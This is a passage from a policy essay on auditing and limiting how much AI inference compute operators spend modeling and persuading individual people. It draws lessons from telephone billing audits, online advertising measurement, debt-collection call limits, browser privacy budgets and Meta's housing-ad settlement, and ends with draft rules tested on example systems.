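Staff can explain decisions when the reasons aren't in the code. An engineer may know why the company ran a job at night on a separate server, and a product manager may know that the company chose one chatbot over another because fewer users canceled. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their accounts with the log. Baker and colleagues expect inconsistencies to be useful, but caution that the usefulness of interviews depends on whether the people involved can lie without being detected.

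Whistleblowers matter most when inspectors don't know that a system exists. An employee can tell a regulator about a second cluster, a supplier paid through another company, or an instruction to turn off logging for important donors. The employee would need a confidential way to report, protection from dismissal, and permission to share the relevant records despite a nondisclosure agreement. Baker and colleagues favor narrow, nonpublic reporting, which would limit exposure of trade secrets and, in this case, donors' personal information.

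How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A company that secretly models a million customers probably needs engineers, marketers and someone to approve the budget, and any of them might object. A two-person consultancy that models 20 rich donors on its own server may have no employees.

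## Learning from audits of telephone bills and online advertising

Nobody has yet inspected a company's records to see how much computation it spent on one person, but auditors have checked other records of individual usage for decades. Telephone operators measure each customer's usage, and regulators in India and the United Kingdom make them submit those measurements to outside auditors. In online advertising, several companies handle each ad and each keeps only part of the record, a problem that a compute audit would share.

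### How a phone call becomes a charge

Network equipment creates a call detail record (CDR) for every call. *Auditing of Billing System of Telecom Service Providers* (Govindarajan) lists the record's contents as the call's start time, end time and duration, and the calling and receiving numbers. One program matches the record to the customer's calling plan, and a second applies the price. About once a month, a third collects the priced calls, adds discounts and taxes, and produces the bill.

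A 200-second call at 10p a minute costs 40p if the operator rounds up to whole minutes and 33.3p if it charges by the second, even though the call detail record is the same. Token counts similarly depend on how cached text is counted, so a regulator would gain little from a more accurate meter until it had settled the counting rule.

A call detail record also has a field identifying the person at the other end of the call, who may not be the one paying for it. A model provider's usage records lack such a field and identify only whoever called the model.

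### Test calls and samples in India

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) replaced its 2006 rules on billing accuracy with new regulations in September 2023. Every operator must appoint an auditor each year from a panel that TRAI selects, and pay for the audit. According to TRAI's *Invitation of Expression of Interest for Empanelment of Auditors* (2023), the panel normally has no more than 15 firms. A firm can't audit the same operator for more than two years in a row, or one it did business with in the previous year. TRAI can send a second firm to repeat the work. If the first report is materially wrong, the firm that wrote it loses a bank guarantee of 200,000 rupees (about $2,400 at the time) and may face further penalties.

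A draft of TRAI's *Guidelines for Audit of the Metering and Billing System* (2023) describes the method in detail, although the final rules changed some particulars. The auditor first examines the central billing system and then each region where the operator holds a license. In each region, the auditor selects at least five pieces of network equipment, preferably new ones, and makes at least ten test calls, messages or data sessions at each. Separate software measures each test, and the auditor compares its readings with the raw call detail records (CDRs).

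The auditor uses test calls to check the meter. To check the bills, the auditor sorts the operator's tariffs into groups, such as those that affect only calls or only data, and picks the five most popular in each group. The auditor then draws a random sample of at least 1,067 subscribers to those tariffs per group, or includes all of them if there are fewer. Using a month of raw records for each person, the auditor calculates what they should have paid and compares that with what they paid.

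The figure of 1,067 comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067,

where z = 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, p = 0.5 is the most cautious assumption about the true share and e is a margin of error of three percentage points. That margin is fairly wide for an error that should almost never happen. If the auditor finds no wrong bills among 1,067, the true share could still be as high as 0.28%, which would be 28,000 people in a group of ten million. The sample is good at catching a mispriced tariff, because that would affect everyone on it, but it could easily miss an error that affects only a few customers.

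The auditor also takes 100 billing complaints, or 10% of the quarter's total if that is fewer, and phones the customers to ask whether the operator resolved them. In its draft regulation, TRAI (2023) counted delivering less than the tariff promised as overcharging. The draft guidelines give the example of a 300-rupee plan that should provide 1 GB of data a day for 30 days but provides only 900 MB a day. The customer is short by 3 GB and should get 30 rupees back.

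The final rules give operators 30 days to hand over raw CDRs, twice as long as the draft did, and base the penalty for overcharging on the amount overcharged, as *Tele.net* reported in *TRAI releases Quality of Service Code of Practice for Metering and Billing* (2023). Operators must refund customers within three months of the audit's findings. Penalties can reach 5 million rupees, or about $60,000, according to Business Standard's *Trai directs annual audit for telcos, asks to refund overcharged tariff* (2023). That is a small sum for a national telephone company, so refunds and repeated audits may influence operators more than the fines do.

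It is hard to tell how much the audits achieve. In its response to the draft, the operator Vodafone Idea (2023) called them "quite useful" for the first eight to ten years but now redundant, and asked TRAI to let operators regulate themselves. It also objected to the staff, systems and storage that the new rules would require. Vodafone Idea has an interest in ending the audits, and bills may have become more accurate partly because operators knew someone would check them. TRAI kept the scheme and was still updating the auditors' contact details in March 2026.

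Missing records have been a problem even in this mature system. After special audits of a few operators, TRAI (2020) suggested that its rules on preserving data might have to change to give auditors a trail to follow. Operators must now keep the records for a year, according to Fox Mandal's *Telcos to Refund Overcharged Amount to Consumers* (2023). Keeping detailed compute logs for four months, as suggested earlier, would protect privacy better but give an auditor much less time to notice that something was missing.

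### Approved meters in the United Kingdom

British regulation focuses more on the system that produces the bills. According to *Metering and billing*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, telephone and internet companies with more than £55 million in relevant annual turnover need approval for their metering and billing systems. Ofcom leaves the assessments to three independent approval bodies, and the national accreditation service checks that these bodies meet an international standard for certifiers.

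Ofcom's *Metering and Billing Direction* requires each company to write a description of its system, including where errors might arise, that a technically literate outsider could follow. The company must also write a plan for measuring those errors, and the approval body must accept both documents. Before changing the system, the company must assess how the change could affect accuracy. It must report its performance every month, and its certificate lasts at most three years.

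The Direction also specifies how accurately the system must measure each use of the service:

| Measurement | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| Length of a call | 1 second or 0.01%, whichever is larger |
| Volume of data | 100 kilobytes or 0.01%, whichever is larger |
| Time of day | 1 second |
| Number of calls or other events | 1 in 25,000 |
| Charge for each event | 0.1p or 0.01%, whichever is larger |

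These limits are strict. An error of 0.01% in the 49,000-token persuasion run described earlier would be about five tokens. A charity that ran it once for each of 10,000 donors would make 320,000 model requests, and its log could be wrong by about 13 of them, fewer than the 32 in a single run. But under the same standard, a provider that handles a billion requests a day could miss 40,000 of them, enough for 1,250 complete runs. A tolerance based on an operator's total therefore can't guarantee that any one person's total is right. A per-person budget would also need a limit on the error in each person's record.

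After a serious failure, the company has five working days to tell its approval body and up to ten more to produce a recovery plan. It must make sure that customers don't lose money. If it can't identify the affected customers, it has to give up the gain by donating an equal sum to charity or adjusting its prices. More than three serious failures within a year trigger a full review of the system. The approval body can withdraw its approval, and Ofcom can take enforcement action.

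A bill can be wrong even when usage is measured correctly. In 2017, Ofcom fined the mobile operator EE £2.7 million, partly for charging customers who phoned its helpline from elsewhere in the European Union as if they had called the United States. EE overcharged more than 30,000 people by about £246,000 in total. The calls took place and their recorded durations could all have been correct, because the error was in the price the system applied. Similarly, a compute log could record the correct number of tokens under the wrong purpose.

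EE had also wrongly concluded that it couldn't identify many of those customers and proposed to give their money to charity. An operator that exceeds a per-person budget might similarly find it convenient not to identify the person affected.

For a compute cap, the most useful part of the Direction is how it treats errors in the customer's favor. It requires wholesalers, which supply call records to other companies, to have controls against undercharging, but makes these controls voluntary for companies that sell to the public, since those companies normally bear the loss themselves. If a wholesaler loses records, a reseller can't bill its customers for those calls, and a charity that earns a share of the revenue from calls to its number receives too little. Ofcom therefore makes companies look for missing records where someone else would lose money, but nobody loses revenue when an operator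 leaves a simulation of a donor out of its records.

Neither country's scheme proves that every bill is right. TUV SUD BABT, one of the British approval bodies, issued the operator KCOM a certificate for a named billing system and a list of services, so it does not cover anything else KCOM might run. According to their agreement with Ofcom, the approval bodies also keep a public list of problems they have found, without naming the companies. This would be easy to copy. Operators could learn that another operator's overnight jobs had bypassed the counter, then check their own, and nobody would have to reveal any donors.

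### Tracing an ad through several companies

In programmatic advertising, software buys and places each ad, often through an auction held while a web page loads. An advertiser usually pays an agency, which bids for space through a demand-side platform. The publisher sells the space through a supply-side platform. Each appearance of an ad is called an impression, and all these companies should have a record of it.

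The *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), published by the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC, tested whether anyone could match the records of online ads from advertiser to publisher. It covered 15 advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, and 12 publishers, including the *Guardian*. The publishers showed 267 million of the advertisers' ads between January and March 2020, but PwC could match only 31 million of them, or 12%, from end to end.

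PwC found that out of every £1 spent on the matched ads, publishers received 51p, agencies 7p, demand-side platforms 8p, supply-side platforms 8p and other technology 11p. The remaining 15p was the gap between the winning bids recorded by buying platforms and the often lower revenue recorded by selling platforms. This gap ranged from nothing to about 86% across the different routes. PwC couldn't say what caused the gap, but possible causes included hidden fees, currency conversion, resale between technology companies and data limitations.

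PwC could calculate the 15% only for the 12% of ads whose records matched, though people often quote it as if it described all the spending. The other 88% could have had a larger or smaller unexplained share. An auditor who reports that only 3% of an operator's computation is unexplained should also have to report how much of the total computation they could trace.

Most of the obstacles were mundane. PwC found at least five date formats. One company wrote 11.01.20, which could mean January or November, while others used a long string of digits. Companies used several names for the same revenue and recorded amounts to between two and nineteen decimal places. Some stored every event, but others kept only totals, which nobody can match to individual ads. Contracts were unclear about who could release what, so as many as four companies had to approve the release of one set of data. AdExchanger's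 *The Big Story* reported that the project had a budget of £300,000 and cost about £1 million. The participants were volunteers and among the best-known companies in the market.

Losses compound when records pass through several handoffs. If each of four handoffs preserved the necessary information 59% of the time, only 12% of the records would match from end to end. AI usage is harder to match than advertising because a persuasion run consists of 32 requests, while an ad is a single event. Even if an auditor could match 99% of individual requests, which would be a very good rate in advertising, only about 72% of runs would match completely, assuming the failures were independent.

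ISBA and PwC repeated the study and published the results in January 2023. The unexplained share of spending had fallen from 15% to 3%, as Mi3's *ISBA study finds greater transparency* reported, and publishers seemed to be getting more of the money. Standard data formats, better access to detailed logs and clearer contracts had made matching easier. According to The Drum (2023), several trade bodies had worked with PwC on a common way for advertisers, publishers and auditors to request data from the platforms.

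Critics replied that the industry still couldn't match 96% of impressions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 88% unmatched in the first study, which covered only ads on participating publishers' sites. Most of the unmatched ads in 2023 involved platforms or publishers outside the study. In 2020, the participating publishers' sites carried 19% of the advertisers' impressions. If the first study had counted all the impressions, it would have matched roughly 2% of them, so the 4% matched in 2023 was probably a small improvement.

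The second study is good evidence that companies can fix their records once they agree on formats and permissions, but much weaker evidence about companies that don't want to be audited. The Drum pointed out that the participants were again premium firms that had opted in, and that less scrupulous vendors would be unlikely to volunteer.

### When the platform does the measuring

Advertisers often rely on the seller of an ad to report how well it worked. In 2016, Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated how long people watched videos. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number who started the video.

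Suppose 100 people start a video, 40 of them leave after one second and the other 60 watch for ten. They watch for 640 seconds in total, an average of 6.4 seconds each. Dividing the total by only the 60 who stayed gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. Facebook told a large ad-buying group that the real overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%. It said the error hadn't affected what advertisers paid, but some advertisers sued, claiming it had influenced what they bought. Facebook settled for $40 million in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing.

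Every viewing time could have been accurate. The problem was the denominator of the average, which advertisers couldn't see because only Facebook had the underlying data. An operator could do the opposite with compute, lowering its average by including people it used no compute on. If a charity uses 2.5 million tokens on each of ten wealthy donors and none on the other 9,990 people in its database, its average is 2,500 tokens per person, which sounds harmless. The aggregate reports suggested earlier would reveal the ten because they group donors by total tokens.

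The Media Rating Council (MRC) exists largely to audit measurements of this kind. The American broadcasting industry founded it in the 1960s, after congressional hearings exposed serious weaknesses in radio and television ratings. The MRC publishes standards and has accounting firms test whether a service follows them and measures what it claims to. A committee of members, including both buyers and sellers of advertising, reviews the results before the MRC grants accreditation. Facebook agreed to an MRC audit in 2017, after advertisers pressed for more outside checks.

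One of the MRC's more useful contributions was defining the unit to be counted. A display ad counts as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for at least one continuous second, and a video ad if at least half are on screen for two. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and an ad that barely meets them has little influence on anyone. Still, two companies that apply the definition correctly should get similar counts. An equivalent for AI would be an agreed rule on when a revised paragraph counts as a new draft. Without one, each operator could decide in its own favor.

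MRC audits are voluntary, and accreditation applies to particular measurements. A platform can have an accredited count of impressions and an unaudited estimate of how many sales they caused. A compute regulator that accredited an operator's token counter would need to make clear that the accreditation does not cover the operator's purpose labels.

### Five differences

Telephone audits work under unusually favorable conditions. The table compares them with those in online advertising and in a compute audit.

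| Condition | Telephone calls | Online advertising | Person-directed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard unit | Seconds, messages and bytes | Impressions, after long disputes over definitions | Tokens, with no agreed rules for drafts or purposes |
| Customer who can check the bill | The person who made the calls | The advertiser, but only in part | The caller can check token charges, but the subject sees no record |
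| Test transactions | Test calls | Test ads and test pages | Test runs inside the system and fictional subjects |
| Independent counterparty record | The other network, for calls between networks | The companies at either end of the sale | The model provider, if the operator rents the model |
| Incentive to complain | Strong when the charge is too high | Strong for advertisers who lose money | Weak, because the subject pays nothing and may not know |

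The unit is probably the easiest of these to fix. A second is the same on every telephone network, but the advertising industry had to negotiate what counts as a view, and did. Regulators could negotiate similar definitions for tokens and drafts. They couldn't standardize influence this way, for reasons discussed earlier, so an agreed unit would make the records comparable but wouldn't make the limit right.

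Telephone customers know roughly whom they called and for how long, but the Direction is based on the premise that they can't reasonably be expected to verify every charge, especially when charges depend on usage. Customers have also had less reason to check since unlimited plans became common. TRAI noted in 2020 that many people would never reach the daily cap on their unlimited calls. Similarly, someone who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot wouldn't notice if it suddenly used ten times as many tokens.

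The subject of a simulation is less able to check the record than any of these customers. A donor remembers receiving a letter, but she never saw the discarded drafts, so she can't check her log entries the way a telephone customer checks a bill. At most, she might recognize a false statement about who started the work or what it was for.

When a call passes between two networks, both generally record it because one will charge the other. When an operator rents a model, the provider's invoices similarly provide a second record of that use. No provider invoices an operator for running a model on its own server, so that use is more like a call through a company's internal switchboard, which neither TRAI nor Ofcom audits.

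Complaints help auditors decide where to look. India's auditors can draw 100 complaints from the operator's own files, but a fundraising company's files will probably contain complaints about too many letters and very few about too much inference. A regulator could treat complaints about contact as a hint, since an operator that writes to someone constantly may also be modeling them intensively. But the operator that uses the most computation on someone might send them only one very good letter.

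### What a compute audit could borrow

Test transactions also work well for inference compute if auditors use two kinds. The closest equivalent to a test call is a run that the auditor starts inside the operator's system. The auditor might request 16 drafts for a fictional donor, count the tokens separately and check that the log contains all 32 requests with the right totals. TRAI's preference for testing new equipment would also make sense here, because a recently added model or scheduled job is more likely to bypass the counter.

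The second kind is a test account that the operator doesn't know about. An auditor could create several fictional donors with different histories, make small gifts and wait for letters. Each letter should have a log entry that the auditor can request afterwards, and a missing entry would be clear evidence of a violation. If two donors differ only in apparent wealth, their entries should show how much more computation the operator spends on the wealthier one.

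Test donors have serious limitations, though. Like a real donor, the auditor sees only the letter, so a false entry that shows one draft would go undetected unless the auditor also inspects the system. Operators may also recognize the test accounts. An auditor can easily invent a donor who gives $20, but a fundraiser who researches a supposed millionaire will quickly discover that no such person exists. Companion apps are easier to test because an auditor can talk to one for months, although doing that by hand would take a lot of work.

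Approved meters would also work well here. A regulator could approve the program through which all of an operator's model requests pass, together with a written account of how requests might bypass it. Any new scorer, model supplier or overnight job would require a fresh assessment, as a change to a British billing system does. Ofcom's £55 million turnover threshold is less suitable. It excludes small telephone companies because they can overcharge relatively few people, but a two-person consultancy can use a great deal of compute on 20 rich donors. A threshold based on the highest compute per subject would make more sense, though the regulator would have to rely on operators to report when they had crossed it.

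The ISBA studies make a strong case for agreeing on common identifiers and formats before anyone needs an audit. The run number described earlier would let an auditor connect an application's log with those of the broker and the providers. Contracts between these companies should also give the auditor permission in advance to see their records, or the auditor could spend the first year of the first investigation asking for access. Keeping only daily totals saves storage, but an auditor couldn't match those totals to the providers' records request by request.

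Accredited auditors could start work fairly soon. TRAI accepts firms that have audited electricity, gas or banking charges, even if they haven't specialized in telephones. A compute regulator could similarly recruit from advertising measurement and telecommunications, and add people who can read a scorer's code. In both India and the UK, the operator chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the operator. India's limit of two consecutive years and its repeat audits reduce that problem, as does Ofcom's rule that a company needs its permission to change approval bodies. Having the regulator assign the auditor would be better still.

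India's sampling method would need to change. It concentrates on the most popular tariffs because an error there affects the most people, but violations of a per-person budget are likely to involve a few unusually valuable targets. If a charity with 10,000 donors exceeds the budget for ten of them, a random sample of 1,067 donors has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the ten. With a million donors, the chance is about 1%. The auditor should therefore check the highest per-person totals first, then a random sample of the rest to look for falsely low totals.

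Recalculating the bill is the part of a telephone audit that is least applicable to inference compute. A telephone auditor can start from raw call detail records because switches create them automatically for every call, and an operator that deleted them would usually lose revenue. With a full set of records, an independent calculation can show whether each customer paid the right amount. An auditor could add up the compute spent modeling a donor just as carefully, but if records were missing, the total could fall below the limit even when the actual compute exceeded it.

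## Setting a limit per person

Even a complete record of the compute spent modeling a donor is of little use until a regulator sets a limit. Debt collectors, advertisers and browser developers already have limits per person, or per close proxy for a person, and their rules show which ways of counting work in practice.

### Seven calls in seven days

US debt collectors must follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation F. Its section *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* bans repeated calls made with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. Because intent is hard to prove, the rule also sets two numerical limits. A collector may call a person about a debt up to seven times in seven consecutive days, and after a conversation it must wait a week before calling again. If they talk on Friday, August 14, the collector can call again on Friday, August 21.

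The limit applies to calls that connect, including those that ring unanswered or go straight to voicemail. Busy signals, texts and emails don't count. If the person agrees to more calls, those calls don't count toward the limit for up to seven days, or until the next conversation.

These details make the rule easy to check against the collector's log, the telephone network's call detail record, or the list of missed calls on the phone of the person being called. Checking it doesn't require knowing why the collector called.

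The numbers create presumptions that either side can rebut. A collector that stays within the limit could still be breaking the law if it makes all seven calls in one day, or calls someone who has already asked it to stop. A collector that exceeds the limit can defend itself by showing, for instance, that it was calling straight back after the line dropped during a settlement negotiation. The CFPB would not accept the excuse that a call was about a "one-time only" discount if the collector could have offered that discount all month. A general ban on harassment also covers texts and emails, including their combined effect with calls.

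The limit applies to each debt separately, which is its weak point. Someone with a medical debt and two credit card debts can receive 21 unanswered calls in a week from one collector, and the collector can choose which debt each call counts toward. (Student loans under a single account number count as one debt.) A compute budget for each campaign would have the same problem, because a charity could aim a spring appeal, a legacy appeal and an emergency appeal at the same donor. The budget should cover everything the operator does to influence that donor.

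### Frequency caps

Advertisers often limit how many times one person sees an ad, for example to three times a day. This is called a frequency cap. The ad server keeps a count for each viewer and chooses a different ad once the count reaches the cap.

Advertisers mostly adopt these caps for commercial reasons, since showing someone the same banner a tenth time wastes money and irritates them. The advertiser therefore wants an accurate count, and it can check the server's figures against the impressions it paid for. An operator that models a donor has no similar reason to stop unless the extra computation costs more than the operator expects to gain from it.

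A frequency cap works only as well as the server can recognize people. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, describes how advertising companies gave each browser an identifier, often through cookies, and logged activity against it. The server may count someone with a phone and a laptop as two people, and may restart the count when someone deletes their cookies. Closer tracking would fix this, but it would reduce privacy as much as linking a donor's accounts would.

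### How a browser spends a privacy budget

The same W3C draft contains a more sophisticated limit. Suppose a shoe shop wants to know which websites' ads led to sales. Each browser stores a private list of the ads its user has seen. When someone buys shoes, the shop asks the browser for a report, which the browser encrypts. An aggregation service combines at least 20 reports, adds random noise and gives the shop only the totals.

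Each report could still reveal a little about the buyer, so the browser limits how much any one site can learn. It measures this in ε (epsilon), a unit from differential privacy, which is a mathematical method for limiting what statistics reveal about an individual. A larger ε allows more to leak. For a search covering several weeks of stored ads, the cost is

budget used = ε × value ÷ maximum value,

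where the value is a number the shop attaches to this sale and the maximum is the largest number it could have attached. In one example from the draft, ε is 1, the value is 3 and the maximum is 7. The browser deducts about 0.43 from the budget of every week in which it finds a relevant ad. A search confined to the current week costs half as much.

Browser developers set the size of the budget. If it is 1 per week, two of these requests use 0.86, and a third fails because it needs 0.43 and only 0.14 remains. The browser then ignores the ads from that week. If it has no other relevant ads, it fills the report with zeros, encrypts it and returns it as usual. The shop can't distinguish this from a real report, which matters because a visible refusal would reveal that the person had seen its ads elsewhere.

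The budget covers one site, one browser profile and one week. The W3C says the unit would ideally be a person but that no useful system could guarantee this, so a donor with two devices has two budgets. It calls the one-week period "largely arbitrary." A longer period would allow a larger budget, but sites that used it up would wait longer for a new one. Clearing the browsing history doesn't refill the budget for past weeks, because the browser stops using ads from those weeks. A compute rule would need a similar provision to stop an operator from restarting a donor's count by giving her a new pseudonym.

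This limit is easier to trust than most because the browser does the counting instead of the shop, and it refuses before any information leaves the device. With person-directed compute, the operator would normally do both the modeling and the counting, unless a regulator required an approved program to run between the operator and its models.

Browsers can also keep a budget shared by all sites, in case several sites combine their data about one person. The W3C found that one group of sites can use up this budget and leave nothing for others, and that when a site suddenly gets fewer results, its operator learns something about the person's activity elsewhere. The shared budget therefore has to be many times larger than each site's, which makes it useful against abuse but too loose to protect privacy by itself.

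A compute budget shared by every operator would have similar problems. If 50 charities write to the same donor, the first few could use up her weekly budget, and the rest would learn that others had spent a lot of compute modeling her. Giving each operator a separate budget is more practical, but the 50 charities could then use 50 budgets' worth of compute to model her.

### The W3C standard after Google's retreat

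Google spent years developing Privacy Sandbox, a set of technologies meant to let advertisers work without tracking people across websites. In October 2025 it dropped most of them. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, cited low adoption and doubts about their value. The dropped technologies included the Attribution Reporting API, Chrome's system for measuring ads. Chrome's removal notice, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, added that most other browsers, apart from Microsoft Edge, had shown no interest in launching it.

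Google still supports the shared W3C standard, whose editors come from Google, Mozilla and Meta. In May 2026 the working group agreed that the specification was ready for review by other W3C groups (Zucker-Scharff, 2026, *Consensus Reached*). The version of September 10, 2026, is a Working Draft, which the W3C can still replace or abandon. The W3C's request for design review, *WG New Spec*, listed no implementation trackers, although developers of Chromium, Mozilla and WebKit had all worked on early implementations. Chrome's *Intent to Prototype* gave no dates. So the budget is carefully designed, but there is no evidence yet of how it performs across millions of browsers.

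Some opponents object to who would run the counter. James Rosewell of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web argued that the standard could give browser companies too much influence over how advertisers measure results, according to Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*. An opinion piece in AdExchanger called the proposal potentially unworkable, partly because of its privacy budget. A compute regulator that relied on a few large model providers to count and refuse requests could face an objection like Rosewell's, especially if those providers also sold their own persuasion tools.

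### Meta's limit on measured outcomes

Calls, impressions and ε measure what a company does, but a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department limited what Meta's algorithm produced. The government alleged that Facebook's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

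An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithm then selects which of those people see it. The "variance" is the difference in demographic makeup between the two groups. If men are 60% of the eligible audience but receive 68% of the impressions, the variance is 8%, because eight of every hundred impressions would have to go to women instead for the two groups to match. Meta's system measures the variance once enough people have seen the ad and keeps correcting delivery for the rest of the campaign, as Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Meta doesn't store users' race, so the system estimates it from surnames and census data about where people live.

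The settlement set no maximum gap for any single ad. It required a certain share of ads to have a gap of at most 10%, and a smaller share to have a gap of at most 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives these figures for ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Measure | Share of ads required by April 2023 | Share required from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
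|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of at most 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, gap of at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, gap of at most 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, gap of at most 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target, including the slightly higher ones for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But the targets weren't especially strict. More than a third of the ads still had a racial gap above 5%, and about one in six had a gap above 10%.

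Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse received totals for each ad but no data on individual users, so it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, had Meta run them through its sampling and estimation software, and compared the results with its own. It also recalculated the real figures from Meta's totals and got exactly the same answers. That match mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic, since Meta supplied the totals.

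Guidehouse also ran a worst-case check, in which it assumed that every ad with a small sample or inconsistent impression counts had failed. The share of ads with a racial gap of at most 10% fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. A compute auditor could do the same with unexplained records, counting them all against the operator and checking whether it still complied.

Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023. Under its terms, the settlement ended on June 27, 2026.

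This is the closest precedent for regulating an AI system by its results, but it has two advantages that a limit on persuasion would lack. Meta knows who saw every ad, whereas an operator can't see what a donor would have done after a different letter. The audience that the advertiser had chosen also provided a natural standard for comparison, but nobody has defined how much influence a fundraising letter should have.

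### Five forms of limit

A regulator could combine these precedents in several ways. The table compares five forms a limit on AI systems could take, with an invented example of each.

| Form | Example | What an auditor would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | 100,000 person-directed tokens a week | Complete token records for each person | A short, efficient search fits under it |
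| Ceiling on candidates | Four drafts compared per message | A log of drafts, including discarded ones | A model can learn to write the winning draft first |
| Ban on a scoring objective | No ranking of replies by the chance that a user stays in the chat | The scorer's code and training data | A different score may reward the same thing |
| Reporting threshold | A report on anyone for whom the operator compares over 100 drafts a month | The same records as a ceiling | It doesn't restrict anything |
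| Limit on measured outcomes | Selected messages may keep at most 2% more users in the chat than unselected ones | A comparison group chosen at random | It needs thousands of people and works after the fact |

A ban has the advantage of applying no matter how much compute an operator uses. If an operator may not rank replies by how likely they are to stop someone from leaving, ranking even two drafts that way breaks the rule, however cheap computation becomes. The Meta settlement contained bans as well as targets. Meta had to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads, and it couldn't offer advertisers targeting options that directly described or related to protected characteristics. But a ban only suits objectives that are nearly always objectionable. Few people would want to outlaw every attempt to predict which letter a donor will like.

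Reporting is the easiest form to introduce, because a badly chosen threshold creates some paperwork but doesn't interrupt anyone's service. It would also supply evidence that regulators lack, such as whether any company compares a thousand drafts for one person. Meta had to report every four months on how often it mislabeled other ads as housing ads, or housing ads as something else. Operators could similarly check a sample of their own purpose labels and report how many were wrong.

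Limits on outcomes come closest to what regulators care about, but small operators couldn't meaningfully comply with them. Suppose 10% of users stay after an unselected goodbye message, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 12%. A test with the usual 80% chance of detecting it would need about 3,800 people in each group. A large companion app could run that test in an afternoon and probably already runs similar ones, but a consultancy with 20 rich donors has far too few people to run it.

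### A first draft of the rule

The simplest version of a per-person budget uses one number:

*In any seven consecutive days, an operator may use no more than 100,000 tokens of person-directed compute on one subject.*

The count includes input and output tokens. The limit allows about two of the 49,000-token persuasion runs described earlier. The period rolls forward each day, as in Regulation F. With a fixed weekly reset like the browser's, an operator could use one allowance on the last evening of the week and another the next morning.

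The table tests the draft on five systems. The workloads are assumptions, partly taken from earlier examples. The tutor reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 for each answer a pupil gives. The companion app reads 500 tokens and writes 50 for each draft, then rereads everything to score that draft.

| System | Activity in a week | Tokens counted | Effect of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion bot | One reply, the best of 16 drafts | 49,000 | Allowed | Miss |
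| Tutor | Five sessions of 20 answers | 230,000 | Stops during the third session | False alarm |
| Advertising ranker | 50 ads, each chosen from 1,000 | 2.5 million | Stops after two ads | Probably a false alarm |
| Research assistant | 100 papers rated for relevance to one patient | 1 million | Stops after ten papers | False alarm |
| Companion app | Seven goodbyes, each the best of eight drafts | 62,000 | Allowed | Miss |

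The draft rule gives the wrong result in all five cases. The advertising ranker is the most debatable, since some people would be happy to see it stop. But it uses a very small model to choose among banners that other people wrote, and the rule halts it after two ads while ignoring the persuasion bot, which should be the higher priority.

Raising or lowering the limit doesn't help. A limit of 40,000 tokens would stop the bot, and the companion app on the fifth night, but would also interrupt the tutor during the first session. A limit of 250,000 would let the tutor finish the week, but it would also let the bot complete five runs on the same person, and it would still stop the research assistant after 25 papers.

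### The revised rule

The main mistakes were counting predictions that the user wanted and ignoring the number of drafts. A revised rule could have four parts:

1. Computation counts if the operator ranks generated messages by the subject's predicted reaction. It doesn't count if the subject asked for that reaction or if the rule protects the purpose, as with fraud warnings.
2. The operator may compare up to four candidates per message and 20 per subject in any seven consecutive days, using no more than 100,000 counted tokens. These limits cover all its campaigns together.
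3. A system that only ranks items written in advance has no ceiling, but the operator reports how many it compares for each person.
4. Exceeding a limit creates a presumption of violation, and staying within the limits creates a presumption of compliance. Either side can rebut them with evidence.

Reading the subject's history and testing messages on a simulated listener both count toward the token limit, and each message tested also counts as a candidate. A system that tests four openings, simulates four replies to each, and tests four answers to every reply would use 68 candidates, far over the limit. After reaching a limit, the operator can still send a single unranked draft. A companion app's user could therefore continue their conversation, but the app could no longer search for the response to a goodbye most likely to keep them from leaving.

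| System | Effect of the revised rule |
|---|---|
| Covert persuasion bot | Can't use 16 drafts; can send up to five replies a week, each the best of four |
| Tutor | Exempt while it ranks explanations by how well the pupil will learn |
| Advertising ranker | Reports 50,000 comparisons for the week |
| Research assistant | Exempt while it ranks papers by relevance |
| Companion app | Can't use eight drafts; with four per goodbye, its allowance lasts five nights |

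This is much better, but the bot's advantage shrinks less than the number of drafts does. By the earlier formula for selection, the best of four drafts gives about 58% of the expected gain from the best of 16. A ceiling of two drafts would cut that to about 32%, and only a ceiling of one would remove the gain. The bot could also still invent identities, as in the Zurich experiment, because that doesn't depend on how many drafts it writes.

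The rule would still stop some useful work. Suppose a clinic has a model write ten reminders about cancer screening for each patient, then sends the one most likely to bring that patient in. The patients didn't ask for this, and the clinic is ranking messages by how it predicts each patient will react, so the limit of four applies and ten reminders exceed it. A regulator could add public health to the list of protected purposes, but then it would have to decide whether a company selling vitamins qualifies.

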